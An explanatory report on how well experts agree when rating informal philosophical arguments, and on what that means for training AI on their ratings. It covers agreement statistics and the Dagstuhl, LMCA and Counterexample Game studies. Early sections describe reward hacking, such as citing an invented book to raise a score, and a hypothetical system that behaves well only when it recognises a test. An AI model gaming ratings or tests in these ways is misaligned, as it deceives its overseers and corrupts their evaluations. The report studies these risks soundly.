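# How reliably experts recognise sound informal arguments, and whether AI can safely be rewarded for arguments experts rate highly

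## What it means to recognise a sound argument, and how agreement is measured

An informal argument gives reasons in ordinary language for a conclusion, and no mechanical procedure can check whether the reasons support it. Such arguments make up most of philosophy, much of law, and most of the debate over what advanced AI will do and how to keep it safe. People who want to know whether an informal argument is good usually ask an expert. How well experts judge these arguments now matters in practice, because developers can train AI systems on those judgments.

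In the simplest form of training on expert ratings, an AI system writes several arguments on the same disputed question, for instance whether a machine could be conscious. Experts rate each argument, and the rating determines its score (the reward). Over many rounds, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of argument that score well. Soundness affects this process only through the ratings, so training favours sound arguments if the experts can recognise them, and otherwise favours whatever the experts respond to instead.

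Because expert time is expensive, a developer may instead use an AI judge, a language model that rates arguments, either to evaluate a system or to provide its reward. Both expert and AI raters carry a risk of reward hacking, in which the system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the rating process without doing the task better. For example, it might cite a book that does not exist, which could raise its score if the rater doesn't check.

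### Where a checker exists and where none does

In mathematics, computers can check proofs without relying on expert judgment. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company also posted a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. In November Computational Complexity (2026) reported another Lean-verified proof, this time from Anthropic, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. A system that trains on proofs can be rewarded according to the checker's result, so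 that an elegant proof with a gap gets no reward.

Even this requires a little judgement, because Lean checks the statement that somebody typed in. A person, or at least something other than Lean, has to decide whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. A reader commenting on the September post at Computational Complexity thought errors were more likely to come from a wrongly coded problem statement than from a bug in Lean.

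Some questions, such as whether humans have free will, can only be assessed by judgement. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual" if it has no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. Ground truth means a correct answer that someone can know independently of the raters. Ethics and consciousness are standard examples. Another of their examples is whether a formal definition faithfully captures an intuitive idea, which Lean cannot settle by checking a proof.

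Cooper and colleagues are betting that people can judge arguments on these questions more easily than they can judge the answers. They use the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Nobody has shown whether the theory is true, but we can still judge the objection that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. The objection is fair against an unrestricted statement of the theory, and nearly irrelevant to someone who has limited the claim to finite cases. For this reason, their dataset of rated critiques pairs a position (a text that argues for something) with a critique (an argument against that text). They also point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, though both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. That is some evidence for their view, but acknowledging an argument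 as important falls well short of agreeing that it is sound.

### Soundness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* sets out formal logic's exact definitions. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time machine; so all toasters are time machines" is valid but not sound, because its premises are false. Invalid arguments with true premises and a true conclusion are more dangerous for a rater. "Popes live in the Vatican, and John Paul II lived in the Vatican, so John Paul II was a pope" is invalid because a gardener could live in the Vatican too. A rater who already believes the conclusion may not notice that it doesn't follow from the premises.

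These definitions fit ordinary arguments badly. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) gives the two usual reasons. First, many good arguments are not strictly valid, because they make their conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For example, ballistics evidence, a witness and a threatening email can make a defendant's guilt likely without proving it. Second, some valid arguments are worthless. The argument "Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, so Marie Curie was a physicist" is valid, but it tells the reader nothing new because the premise already states the conclusion.

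So "sound", when applied to an informal argument, needs a looser meaning: the premises are true, and they give the conclusion the support that the argument claims for them. An argument that claims only to make something probable is sound if it does make it probable. (The Curie argument passes, so soundness is not the whole of merit. It is the part that matters most if people are going to act on the conclusion.)

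The most widely taught method for testing whether an informal argument is sound comes from a 1977 textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes it as three requirements. The premises must be acceptable, meaning true or otherwise reasonable to hold. They must be relevant, meaning they lend the conclusion at least some support. Together they must be sufficient, meaning they support the conclusion enough to warrant accepting it with the confidence claimed. After decades of criticism, Blair concludes in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria still have a place, but in much-modified roles.

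Each of the three criteria leaves room for honest disagreement, and acceptability leaves the most. Moral premises are hard to call true or false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when an argument is meant to persuade, its premises may also have to be acceptable to the audience. Requiring this makes the test partly one of persuasiveness. Real arguments also leave premises unstated, so raters have to supply them before applying the criteria, and two careful raters who supply different premises are judging different arguments.

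Hoffmann and Catrambone offer a way to tell which judgements are likely to be firm. Their example is the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 case for early action on climate change, which says that the benefits of acting far outweigh the costs of not acting. An argument for that conclusion has to address both acting and not acting. If one half is missing, anybody who understands the conclusion can see that the premises are insufficient, whatever their politics. By contrast, competent economists dispute Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, the rate at which his team marked down future costs and benefits. Hoffmann and Catrambone conclude that people can identify certain defects objectively even where they cannot agree on what makes an argument good. Two coders applying their list of defects reached good to very good agreement, though only after substantial training and under laboratory conditions.

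### Soundness and persuasiveness

Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves its audience, whether or not it is sound. An invented case shows how persuasiveness and soundness can differ. An AI system has passed all 10,000 of its safety tests, and a panel reads two arguments about whether to release it. The first is that the system is safe because it has passed every test, veterans of the aircraft industry designed the tests, and no aeroplane ever faced so many. The second is that the passes alone cannot show that the system is safe, because a system that recognised every test and behaved well only during tests would also have passed all 10,000.

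The argument for release will persuade many readers because it has a large number, a respected profession and a clear recommendation. Its premises may all be true, but the remark about aeroplanes is irrelevant, and the rest is insufficient because it doesn't rule out a system that recognises tests. The cautious argument is sound, but some raters would mark it down for being dry, a little pedantic and no help to a panel that has to decide by Friday. A panel of people who break into computer systems for a living might rank the two the other way round. Persuasiveness, unlike soundness, depends on the audience. Hoffmann and Catrambone, following the philosopher Richard Feldman, note that it varies even with how stubborn or gullible the audience is.

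Logic studies how well an argument justifies its conclusion, and rhetoric studies how well it persuades. Some theorists define a fallacy as a pattern of argument that persuades more than its value as evidence warrants. Justification and persuasiveness are harder to separate when rating arguments than in theory. *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, used 304 short arguments from debate websites. Three experts had scored each argument on fifteen qualities, including cogency (acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises) and effectiveness (success in persuading). Separately, crowd workers had compared pairs of arguments and picked the more convincing one. Across 736 pairs, the workers' choices correlated at 0.59 with both the experts' cogency scores and their effectiveness scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking.

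Cogent arguments may really persuade better, at least among brief posts by amateurs, or the experts may have let their score for one quality influence their score for the other. Wachsmuth and colleagues concede that some of the fifteen qualities are hard to separate in practice. Either way, the posts did not come from a system trained to earn high ratings, so we can infer little from the figures about arguments that do.

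### Measuring agreement

Experts' ability to recognise soundness is hard to observe directly, but it is easy to observe whether they agree with one another. Most of the available numbers measure this inter-rater agreement, which is how closely people's judgements match when they judge the same items independently.

The obvious measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For more than two raters, Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, counts the pairs of raters who agree. If three of five raters accept an argument and two reject it, four of the ten possible pairs agree, so agreement on that argument is 40%. The overall figure is the average across arguments.

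Raw agreement rates can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance, and they do so more often when there are fewer categories. Suppose two raters each accept 32 of the same 100 arguments and give the same verdict on 68. If each had picked 32 at random, both would accept a given argument with probability 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10, and both would reject it with probability 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.46. They would therefore agree on about 56 arguments by chance.

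| Verdicts on 100 arguments | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 16 | 10 |
| Both reject | 52 | 46 |
| One accepts, one rejects | 32 | 44 |

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

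Here that is (0.68 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The top row of the table shows that one rater accepted 32 arguments and the other accepted only half of those.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, which Gwet lists among its paradoxes. Two raters who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of 0.80 if each accepts half of them, but only 0.44 if each accepts a tenth. A low kappa from a very selective process therefore needs careful interpretation, ideally alongside the raw percentages.

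For numerical ratings, such as marks out of 100, exact matches are rare, so the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than from the raters or noise. Suppose true differences between arguments contribute a variance of 100, differences in how harshly people mark contribute 50, and everything else (mood, fatigue, a misread paragraph) contributes 150. The intraclass correlation is then 100 / 300, or 0.33. Experts who agree poorly as individuals can still give a fairly steady collective rating, because averaging reduces the variance from raters and noise. If a fresh panel of ten rates each argument and only the mean counts, that variance falls from 200 to 20, and the intraclass correlation rises to 100 / 120, or 0.83.

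### Reliability and validity

All of these measures concern reliability, which is whether repeated or independent ratings give the same result. Validity, in the statistical rather than the logical sense, is whether the ratings track what they are meant to measure, in this case soundness. Gwet treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since raters who often agree may be agreeing on the wrong category.

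Low agreement limits how closely ratings can track soundness. If harshness and noise are unrelated to soundness, the correlation between ratings and soundness cannot exceed the square root of the intraclass correlation. This ceiling is 0.58 for the single rater above and 0.91 for the panel of ten. High agreement, however, does not guarantee any minimum correlation with soundness. Suppose two raters approve of whatever is fluently written, half the arguments they rate are sound, and fluency is equally common among sound and unsound arguments. The raters will agree on nearly everything, with a kappa close to 1, but each will be right only half the time. A panel of a hundred such raters would do no better. The intraclass correlation would not reveal the problem either, because fluency is a property of the argument, so the formula counts a shared taste for it as variation between items.

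In medicine, a researcher can compare diagnoses with a later biopsy. Gwet calls such a reference the gold standard and points out that some ratings have none, such as a shopper's score for customer service, which is only an opinion. Informal arguments fall between these two cases. There is usually a fact about whether the premises support the conclusion, but there is no gold standard to check it against. Evidence on validity therefore has to be less direct. It can come from arguments whose flaws were discovered later, or from tasks in which the experimenter knew the answer and the judge did not.

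The remaining empirical questions are whether experts agree about which informal arguments are sound, and whether they are right when they agree. If they disagree, the reward is mostly noise and individual taste, and a system trained on it will learn slowly or learn the raters' preferences. If they agree but are wrong, training will teach the system their shared mistake, and the agreement statistics will still be high.

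## Experiments in which philosophers and researchers rate the same arguments

The most direct way to test whether experts agree about informal arguments is to have several of them score the same arguments without conferring. Three groups of researchers have done this, using very different methods. In one study, some pairs of raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict, while in another, six raters gave similar scores on nearly everything.

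### Short posts from debate websites

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) first published the Dagstuhl corpus, which contains the three experts' scores for debate-website posts described earlier, in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. It covers 320 posts, twenty on each of sixteen topics, and the experts rated each post low, medium or high on each of the fifteen qualities. The posts are brief and rough. One argues that the common good matters more than personal pursuits by listing Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King as people who served the common good and won honour for it.

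Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, report the experts' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with more than two raters and with marks on a scale. Alpha was 0.44 for overall quality, 0.38 for cogency and 0.27 for sufficiency alone. All three experts regarded 304 of the posts as arguments and gave the same overall mark to 134 of them. If anything, these figures overstate how well experts agree, since the organisers picked these three from a pool of seven because they agreed well in a pilot.

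Training in argumentation does not seem to have increased agreement much. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave the same posts, with simpler definitions, to undergraduates with no background in the field. Across all fifteen qualities, the students had an alpha of 0.37, compared with 0.40 for the experts, although the researchers raised the students' figure by keeping only the three most consistent ratings wherever a post had more. Alpha was only 0.25 for students and experts together, so the two groups may have been applying somewhat different standards.

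Wachsmuth and colleagues had 102 crowd workers rate the posts, collecting ten ratings of each. They then split the ten into two groups of five. Although the task, posts and definitions were the same for both groups, one group's average cogency scores agreed with the experts' at 0.38 and the other's at 0.05.

The experts' alpha for whether a post rebuts the obvious counterarguments was 0.17, one of their lowest. Yet they were unanimous about this on 136 posts, more than for any other quality. Hardly any of the posts rebutted anything, so most ratings were at the bottom of the scale and chance alone would have produced most of the agreement. Alpha discounts agreement expected by chance, so it can be low even when three experts judge the posts in much the same way.

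For other qualities the problem was real. Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate it with an argument against the death penalty, taken from a BBC web page rather than the corpus. The argument is that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, which execution violates. The reasoning is coherent, but a reader who rejects the premise, perhaps with a particular murder in mind, may well give it a lower score. That score would partly reflect the reader's view of capital punishment.

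### A dataset of rated critiques

Cooper and colleagues' dataset avoids some of this because its raters read a position and a critique of it, and judge how much the critique weakens the position rather than whether the position is right. The team is betting that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when raters see them next to the claims they respond to. For example, someone might reply to the death penalty argument that the right to life cannot be inalienable if killing in self-defence is permissible. A supporter and an opponent of capital punishment might agree on how much that reply weakens the argument and still vote differently afterwards.

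Cooper and colleagues add that judging one quality of a critique at a time sometimes helps. They also assume that judging arguments eventually leads people to better conclusions. Almost their only support for this is the observation that people settle philosophical questions, to the extent they settle them, by weighing arguments.

The 2025 paper covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. The positions come from sources including books, blogs, magazines and students' philosophy coursework, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the post in which the team first offered the data to other researchers, called the dataset "half-baked" and noted that only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory. About a year later, *Introducing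 the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that the collection, by then named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

The dataset has grown, but one person still does most of the rating. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and the totals imply that more than half of them have only one rating, so most of the scores reflect Cooper's judgement alone. Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, and longer ones sometimes take more than half an hour.

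Raters score seven things, each from 0 to 1.

| Quality | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
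| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength measures how far the critique refutes the position. If half of a position depends on some claim, and a critique makes that claim half as believable, the product is 0.25. One of the rubric's examples shows why raters need both numbers. The position is that an AI able to remember everything is *potentially* very dangerous, and the critic describes an agent that remembers a great deal and is harmless. The counterexample may be good, so strength is fairly high. But it only refutes the claim that such an agent is *necessarily* dangerous, which is not part of the position, so centrality and the product are both close to 0.

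Raters divide a critique's merit between centrality and strength in different ways. On a critique of approval voting, which lets voters back as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. The team uses only the product to compare raters.

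Several rules in the rubric push raters towards soundness and away from persuasiveness. An appeal to authority adds no strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets no credit as a critique of dualism. Strength also doesn't depend on how confidently the critic writes. A critique scores very low if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. Style can still affect the overall score, since insight and good writing may raise a middling one from about 0.5 to 0.6.

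The raters could not see who or what had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a language model. This weakened the blinding, because a rater who expects little from machine-written critiques could mark them down for being machine-written.

### The rating test

The team drew 52 critiques of 19 positions at random to test how far other people shared Cooper's judgements. Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. None of them saw the others' scores at this stage. The other raters usually knew which critiques belonged to the test, but Cooper did not. Cooper had also scored many of the critiques before, under earlier versions of the rubric.

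Cooper then reviewed nearly all of the 52 again, still without seeing the other people's scores but with access to the best AI judges' ratings. After that, the raters discussed their disagreements for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and for some more time in writing. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not just because the others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two ratings as a weighted average of the differences between their scores. The weights are 0.5 for the overall score, 0.2 for the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each for clarity and correctness, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. If two raters differ by 0.1 on the overall score and by 0.1 on the product, and match on everything else, the distance is 0.07. The team compared each rater's first and last ratings with the average of everyone's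 last ratings. Each range below runs from the rater nearest that average to the rater furthest from it.

| Distance from the final average | First ratings | Final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| The 23 that all six people rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 |

The final distances are small, but they slightly understate disagreement because each rater's own score is part of the average. Unlike kappa, they also don't correct for chance agreement. Overall scores in the dataset average only a bit over 0.3, and many of the critiques are plainly bad, so some of the closeness comes from raters all giving those critiques low scores.

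Agreement that appears only after eight hours of talk invites suspicion, because people who talk for eight hours may converge on whoever argues best or holds out longest. Cooper's own scores suggest that this was not the main thing going on. The first ones were 0.123 from the eventual average. After the solitary second look they were 0.077 away, which is most of the distance Cooper would travel. Cooper's impression was that the second look itself had helped much more than the AI judges' ratings had. A good part of the initial disagreement was apparently just error of a kind that a patient reader can find alone. (Cooper's checked scores did feed into the discussion, so they may also have pulled the average towards themselves.)

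If ratings are used as a reward, their order matters more than the exact scores, because training depends on which of several arguments scores higher. The raters ordered critiques well even in their first ratings. The team compared pairs of critiques of the same position and penalised a rater for each pair in the wrong order by the size of the gap between the two. The average penalties for the first ratings were between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.173 for random scores on the larger dataset. But few positions in the test had several critiques of clearly different quality, and Cooper and colleagues advise taking the results with "a large pinch of salt".

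### What the raters disagreed about

Large initial disagreements came most often from reading a text differently, or from different views on how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Some were about more substantive questions, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Disagreements about correctness tended to be trivial ones in which someone had guessed badly at the proportion of true statements and conceded the point at once.

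Background knowledge also made it harder to rate critiques consistently. One position was that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and on the fact that the child from the deaf embryo would otherwise not have existed. Many people initially find this view of wrongness attractive, but philosophers know of serious objections to it. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique as it would strike a newcomer or as it stands after those objections. They tried to balance the two, but did not always strike the same balance.

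Discussion reduced the vast majority of the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three stayed large, and in one of these the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible.

Another critique relied on an intuition. It responded to the position that poverty does not reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the first free to walk. There is little more to say to a reader who doesn't find this odd. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, Kastner and Nguyen gave it 0.70, and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. By the team's measure, Cooper and Oesterheld were 0.40 apart, several times the usual distance from the average.

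The last dispute concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live and with whom. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. They could not agree on whether anyone who proposes forced relocation must already have considered this objection and decided that equality matters more.

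In one encouraging case, by contrast, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely on the critique's strength. This has to happen if arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. But this was a single critique, and the raters agreed after discussing it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but cannot eliminate it, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

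How much the experts agree also limits how well anything can predict their scores. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's grade on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, and the benchmark's creators put the highest achievable correlation at about 0.85. That ceiling is roughly the square root of the reliability of the experts' scores, which would therefore be about 0.72. This is far higher than the Dagstuhl experts' agreement suggests, but more than a quarter of the variation in scores would still come from noise and personal taste.

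### The Aunt Dahlia critique

Philosophers since David Hume have argued about whether a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises, or an "ought" from an "is". One position in LMCA is that this is easy to prove, using an example with characters from P. G. Wodehouse. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact, one about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other about how reliable her beliefs are.

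A critic replies that the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because its first premise already contains an "ought". Cooper and Oesterheld each gave this critique 0 overall, and Nguyen gave it 0.05. All three gave it full marks for clarity and centrality, so they thought it was clear and aimed at the right target, but wrong.

The first premise uses the word "ought" only to report what Aunt Dahlia believes. An anthropologist with no moral opinions could confirm the premise by asking her. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could also confirm it without inconsistency, which would be impossible if the premise asserted an obligation. The objection fails because the critic has mistaken a statement about a moral belief for a moral statement.

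The critique sounds right because it resembles a correct and familiar diagnosis. Most bad attempts to get an "ought" from an "is" do hide a moral claim among the premises, and philosophy students learn to look for it. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the critique 0.9. It wrote in its reasoning that the first premise describes a belief, but still called the hidden "ought" a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a verdict without much thought. Showing models worked examples made them more thorough and prevented some of these mistakes. Newer models match the experts' ratings more closely, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a small model that improved after training on those ratings.

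Another critique of the same argument locates the "ought" in the second premise. To say that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is partly to say that whenever she thinks we ought to do something, we ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. The three raters gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. They agreed as closely on this good critique as on the bad one, and the scores alone would not show that their verdict on the good one is less secure. A defender of the proof could answer that the second premise has moral consequences only because of what Aunt Dahlia happens to believe. If all her beliefs were about racehorses, the same premise would not oblige anyone to do anything. That answer may fail, but a competent philosopher could still defend it, whereas anyone can confirm the first critic's mistake in a minute or two.

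### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers have long used counterexamples to test definitions. When Cephalus suggests in Plato's *Republic* that justice is paying one's debts, Socrates asks about a man who lends out a weapon, goes mad and then wants it back. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models find counterexamples to definitions and repair the definitions in response. Daniel Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of twenty concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. One copy of a model then gave a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated.

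Drucker, the linguist Kyle Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples, all from early rounds in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts. They could accept a counterexample for showing that the definition was too broad or too narrow, or reject it because the definition handled the case correctly or the case was too confused to judge. They did not know which round each counterexample came from.

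On average, two raters gave the same verdict on 68% of the items, and the raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples. The worked example of kappa above used these rates, and chance explained most of the agreement. The kappas for the ten pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 and averaged 0.27. The raters also scored how important each counterexample was, from a trivial edge case to a fundamental flaw, and the correlations between two raters' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.52.

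Some cases were easy to judge. All five raters accepted the model's counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, which was a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the evening. They all rejected a counterexample to a definition of *neighbour* that required close proximity. It described a farming family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away, and the raters pointed out that two miles can be close in the country.

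In other cases, the raters disagreed and could explain why. One definition of *accuse* was to say that someone did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. One thought that the mother *was* making an accusation and that the definition captured it. The last thought that the definition was ambiguous, because it could mean either saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it *and* that it was wrong. None of the raters had misread anything or been careless, so a patient second look like the one that helped Cooper might not have changed anyone's mind.

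Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the 60 counterexamples and accepted 60% of them, nearly twice the human rate. In 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a human rater, the model had accepted the counterexample and the human had rejected it. Even so, its kappa with the human majority was 0.42, and its kappas with individual humans averaged 0.33, slightly higher than the humans' agreement with one another. A judge can therefore agree with experts as well as they agree with each other and still accept far too many counterexamples, which the agreement figures alone would not reveal.

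One disputed counterexample described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the humans said this is not a game. The model accepted it as one and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, an appeal that would have earned no credit under the LMCA rubric. The humans' comments were often much shorter ("classic!") and more hesitant than the model's.

Drucker and Mahowald used the model's ratings to track the game over more rounds. When Opus 4.5 played against itself, it rated 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round on. In a version that mixed three companies' models for 50 rounds, the share of counterexamples rated valid fell from 48% to 9%, while the definitions grew from 11 words to 95. The model's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose for about two rounds and then stopped rising. The later definitions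 read like lists of exceptions, many presumably added in response to invalid counterexamples. Because the model accepts too many counterexamples, Drucker and Mahowald treat its validity figures as upper limits.

### Why agreement varies so much

The three studies report different statistics, and a kappa of 0.27 and a distance of 0.06 cannot be converted to a common scale. But LMCA's raters clearly agreed more than those in the other two studies, and several differences in method could explain why.

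The rubric may explain why LMCA's raters agreed more than Dagstuhl's. Dagstuhl's experts also had written definitions, so having guidelines is not enough. But LMCA's guidelines run to several pages and settle in advance many questions on which thoughtful people would otherwise disagree, such as how to treat an ambiguous sentence or an appeal to authority. This makes ratings more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the rules are good. Raters following a rubric that gave appeals to authority full marks would have agreed just as much.

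Context probably helped as well. An LMCA rater can compare the critique with a particular text, while a Dagstuhl rater had to decide whether a standalone post gave enough support for, for example, putting the common good before personal pursuits. Cooper and colleagues think several of their own remaining disputes arose because the positions had too little context. If the housing proposal had included a paragraph on freedom of choice, raters would not have had to guess whether it already took the objection into account.

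In the Counterexample Game, by contrast, the verdict often depends on little more than an intuition about a case, such as whether rule-free make-believe is a game. The LMCA dispute about the person born without legs was similar, and hours of discussion failed to settle it. Cooper and colleagues found that clashes of intuition caused much less of their disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but most of their critiques give a rater more than intuition to go on. They would presumably have agreed less if every case had rested on intuition.

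Four of the six people in the rating test co-wrote the LMCA paper, and the other two are thanked in its acknowledgements for helpful discussions. The Counterexample Game drew its raters from a single university, though they apparently still didn't agree much. The choice of raters can greatly affect agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts, using the same guidelines throughout. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, depending mainly on which annotators had worked on the batch and very little on the topic.

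People who agree because they have worked together for years may have learned to recognise the same flaws, or to overlook the same ones. LMCA's data cannot distinguish these explanations. Even starting to distinguish them would require raters from outside the group, ideally philosophers who dislike its assumptions.

The mix of easy and hard items also affects how closely raters agree, and can matter more than anything else. In *Assessing Argument Diagrams in an Ill-defined Domain*, Pinkwart, Lynch and colleagues had two legal experts grade 57 diagrams in which law students had mapped an oral argument before the US Supreme Court. The experts had agreed on the criteria beforehand. Their kappa, in a version that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.74. It rose to 0.83 without the diagrams of middling quality, and was 0.10 on those diagrams alone. Part of that gap comes from how kappa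 is calculated, since items of similar quality leave graders little real variation to agree about. But LMCA's raters also found scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to assign precisely. When they discussed a small difference in that range, they sometimes could not find any reason for it, whereas a difference near 0 or 1 usually had a cause that somebody could name.

When an AI system is first trained on expert ratings, it will write plenty of obviously bad arguments, and experts will agree in rating them low. As it improves, more of its arguments will be of the kind experts agree on least, so its reward will depend more on noise and the raters' tastes.

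None of the three studies had a ground truth, so when LMCA's raters converged, the "final average" they approached was only their own. Forecasting may hint at what an outside check might reveal, because its written arguments come with predictions that can later be checked against events. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities with their reasons, and other people rated many of those reasons for quality.

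Human ratings of the explanations correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. A weak correlation is to be expected, because a well-reasoned forecast can be unlucky. Over a whole season, the correlation between a forecaster's ratings and accuracy was 0.40. A language model that scored the same explanations for sixty patterns of good and bad reasoning did better, with correlations of 0.23 for individual forecasts and 0.50 for forecasters over a season. In a newer set of forecasts, the human ratings did about as well as the model on individual forecasts but much worse on forecasters' overall accuracy. The human ratings were more closely related to length, correlating at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although forecasts with longer explanations were hardly any more accurate.

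Raters who share a preference for length will agree with one another, and their agreement will look like skill. LMCA's rubric does not reward length, and its raters spent far more effort on each item than tournament participants are likely to have done. But Cooper and colleagues mention that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always rated strong. These critiques may well be strong, but there is no answer key, and only the people who wrote them have checked.

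## Surveys showing how philosophers' own views affect their judgement of arguments

Most people qualified to rate a philosophical argument already have an opinion about its conclusion. If that opinion influences their ratings, a panel's verdict depends partly on who is on it. Researchers have studied this mainly with arguments about the existence of God, on which many philosophers hold firm and opposing views.

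### Ratings of arguments about God

Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt surveyed 802 people, mostly professional philosophers and graduate students, for *How Do Philosophers Evaluate Natural Theological Arguments?* (2016). The respondents rated the strength of 16 arguments, eight for the existence of God and eight against, on a five-point scale. On average, theists gave the eight arguments for God's existence a total of 25.5 points out of 40, and atheists gave them 13.4.

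Theists' and atheists' ratings of the cosmological argument (from the existence of the universe to a first cause) differed by about two points. Their ratings of the argument from evil (that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering) hardly differed. So philosophers don't mark down every argument whose conclusion they reject. Theists have been trying to answer the argument from evil for centuries, and many may rate it as a serious challenge even though they think it has an answer.

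Respondents saw only the names of the arguments, so they may have had different versions in mind. A theist reading "the cosmological argument" might recall the best modern version, and an atheist a feeble one from a first-year lecture. Their ratings could then differ even if both were accurate. Kevin Tobia raised this problem in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* (2016), about an earlier study by De Cruz that used the same format.

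The respondents also chose to take part, so people with strong feelings about religion may be overrepresented. The survey cannot show whether belief in God makes the cosmological argument look stronger or whether people became theists because they found the argument strong. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, describes these findings as a correlation.

### Two mirror-image arguments

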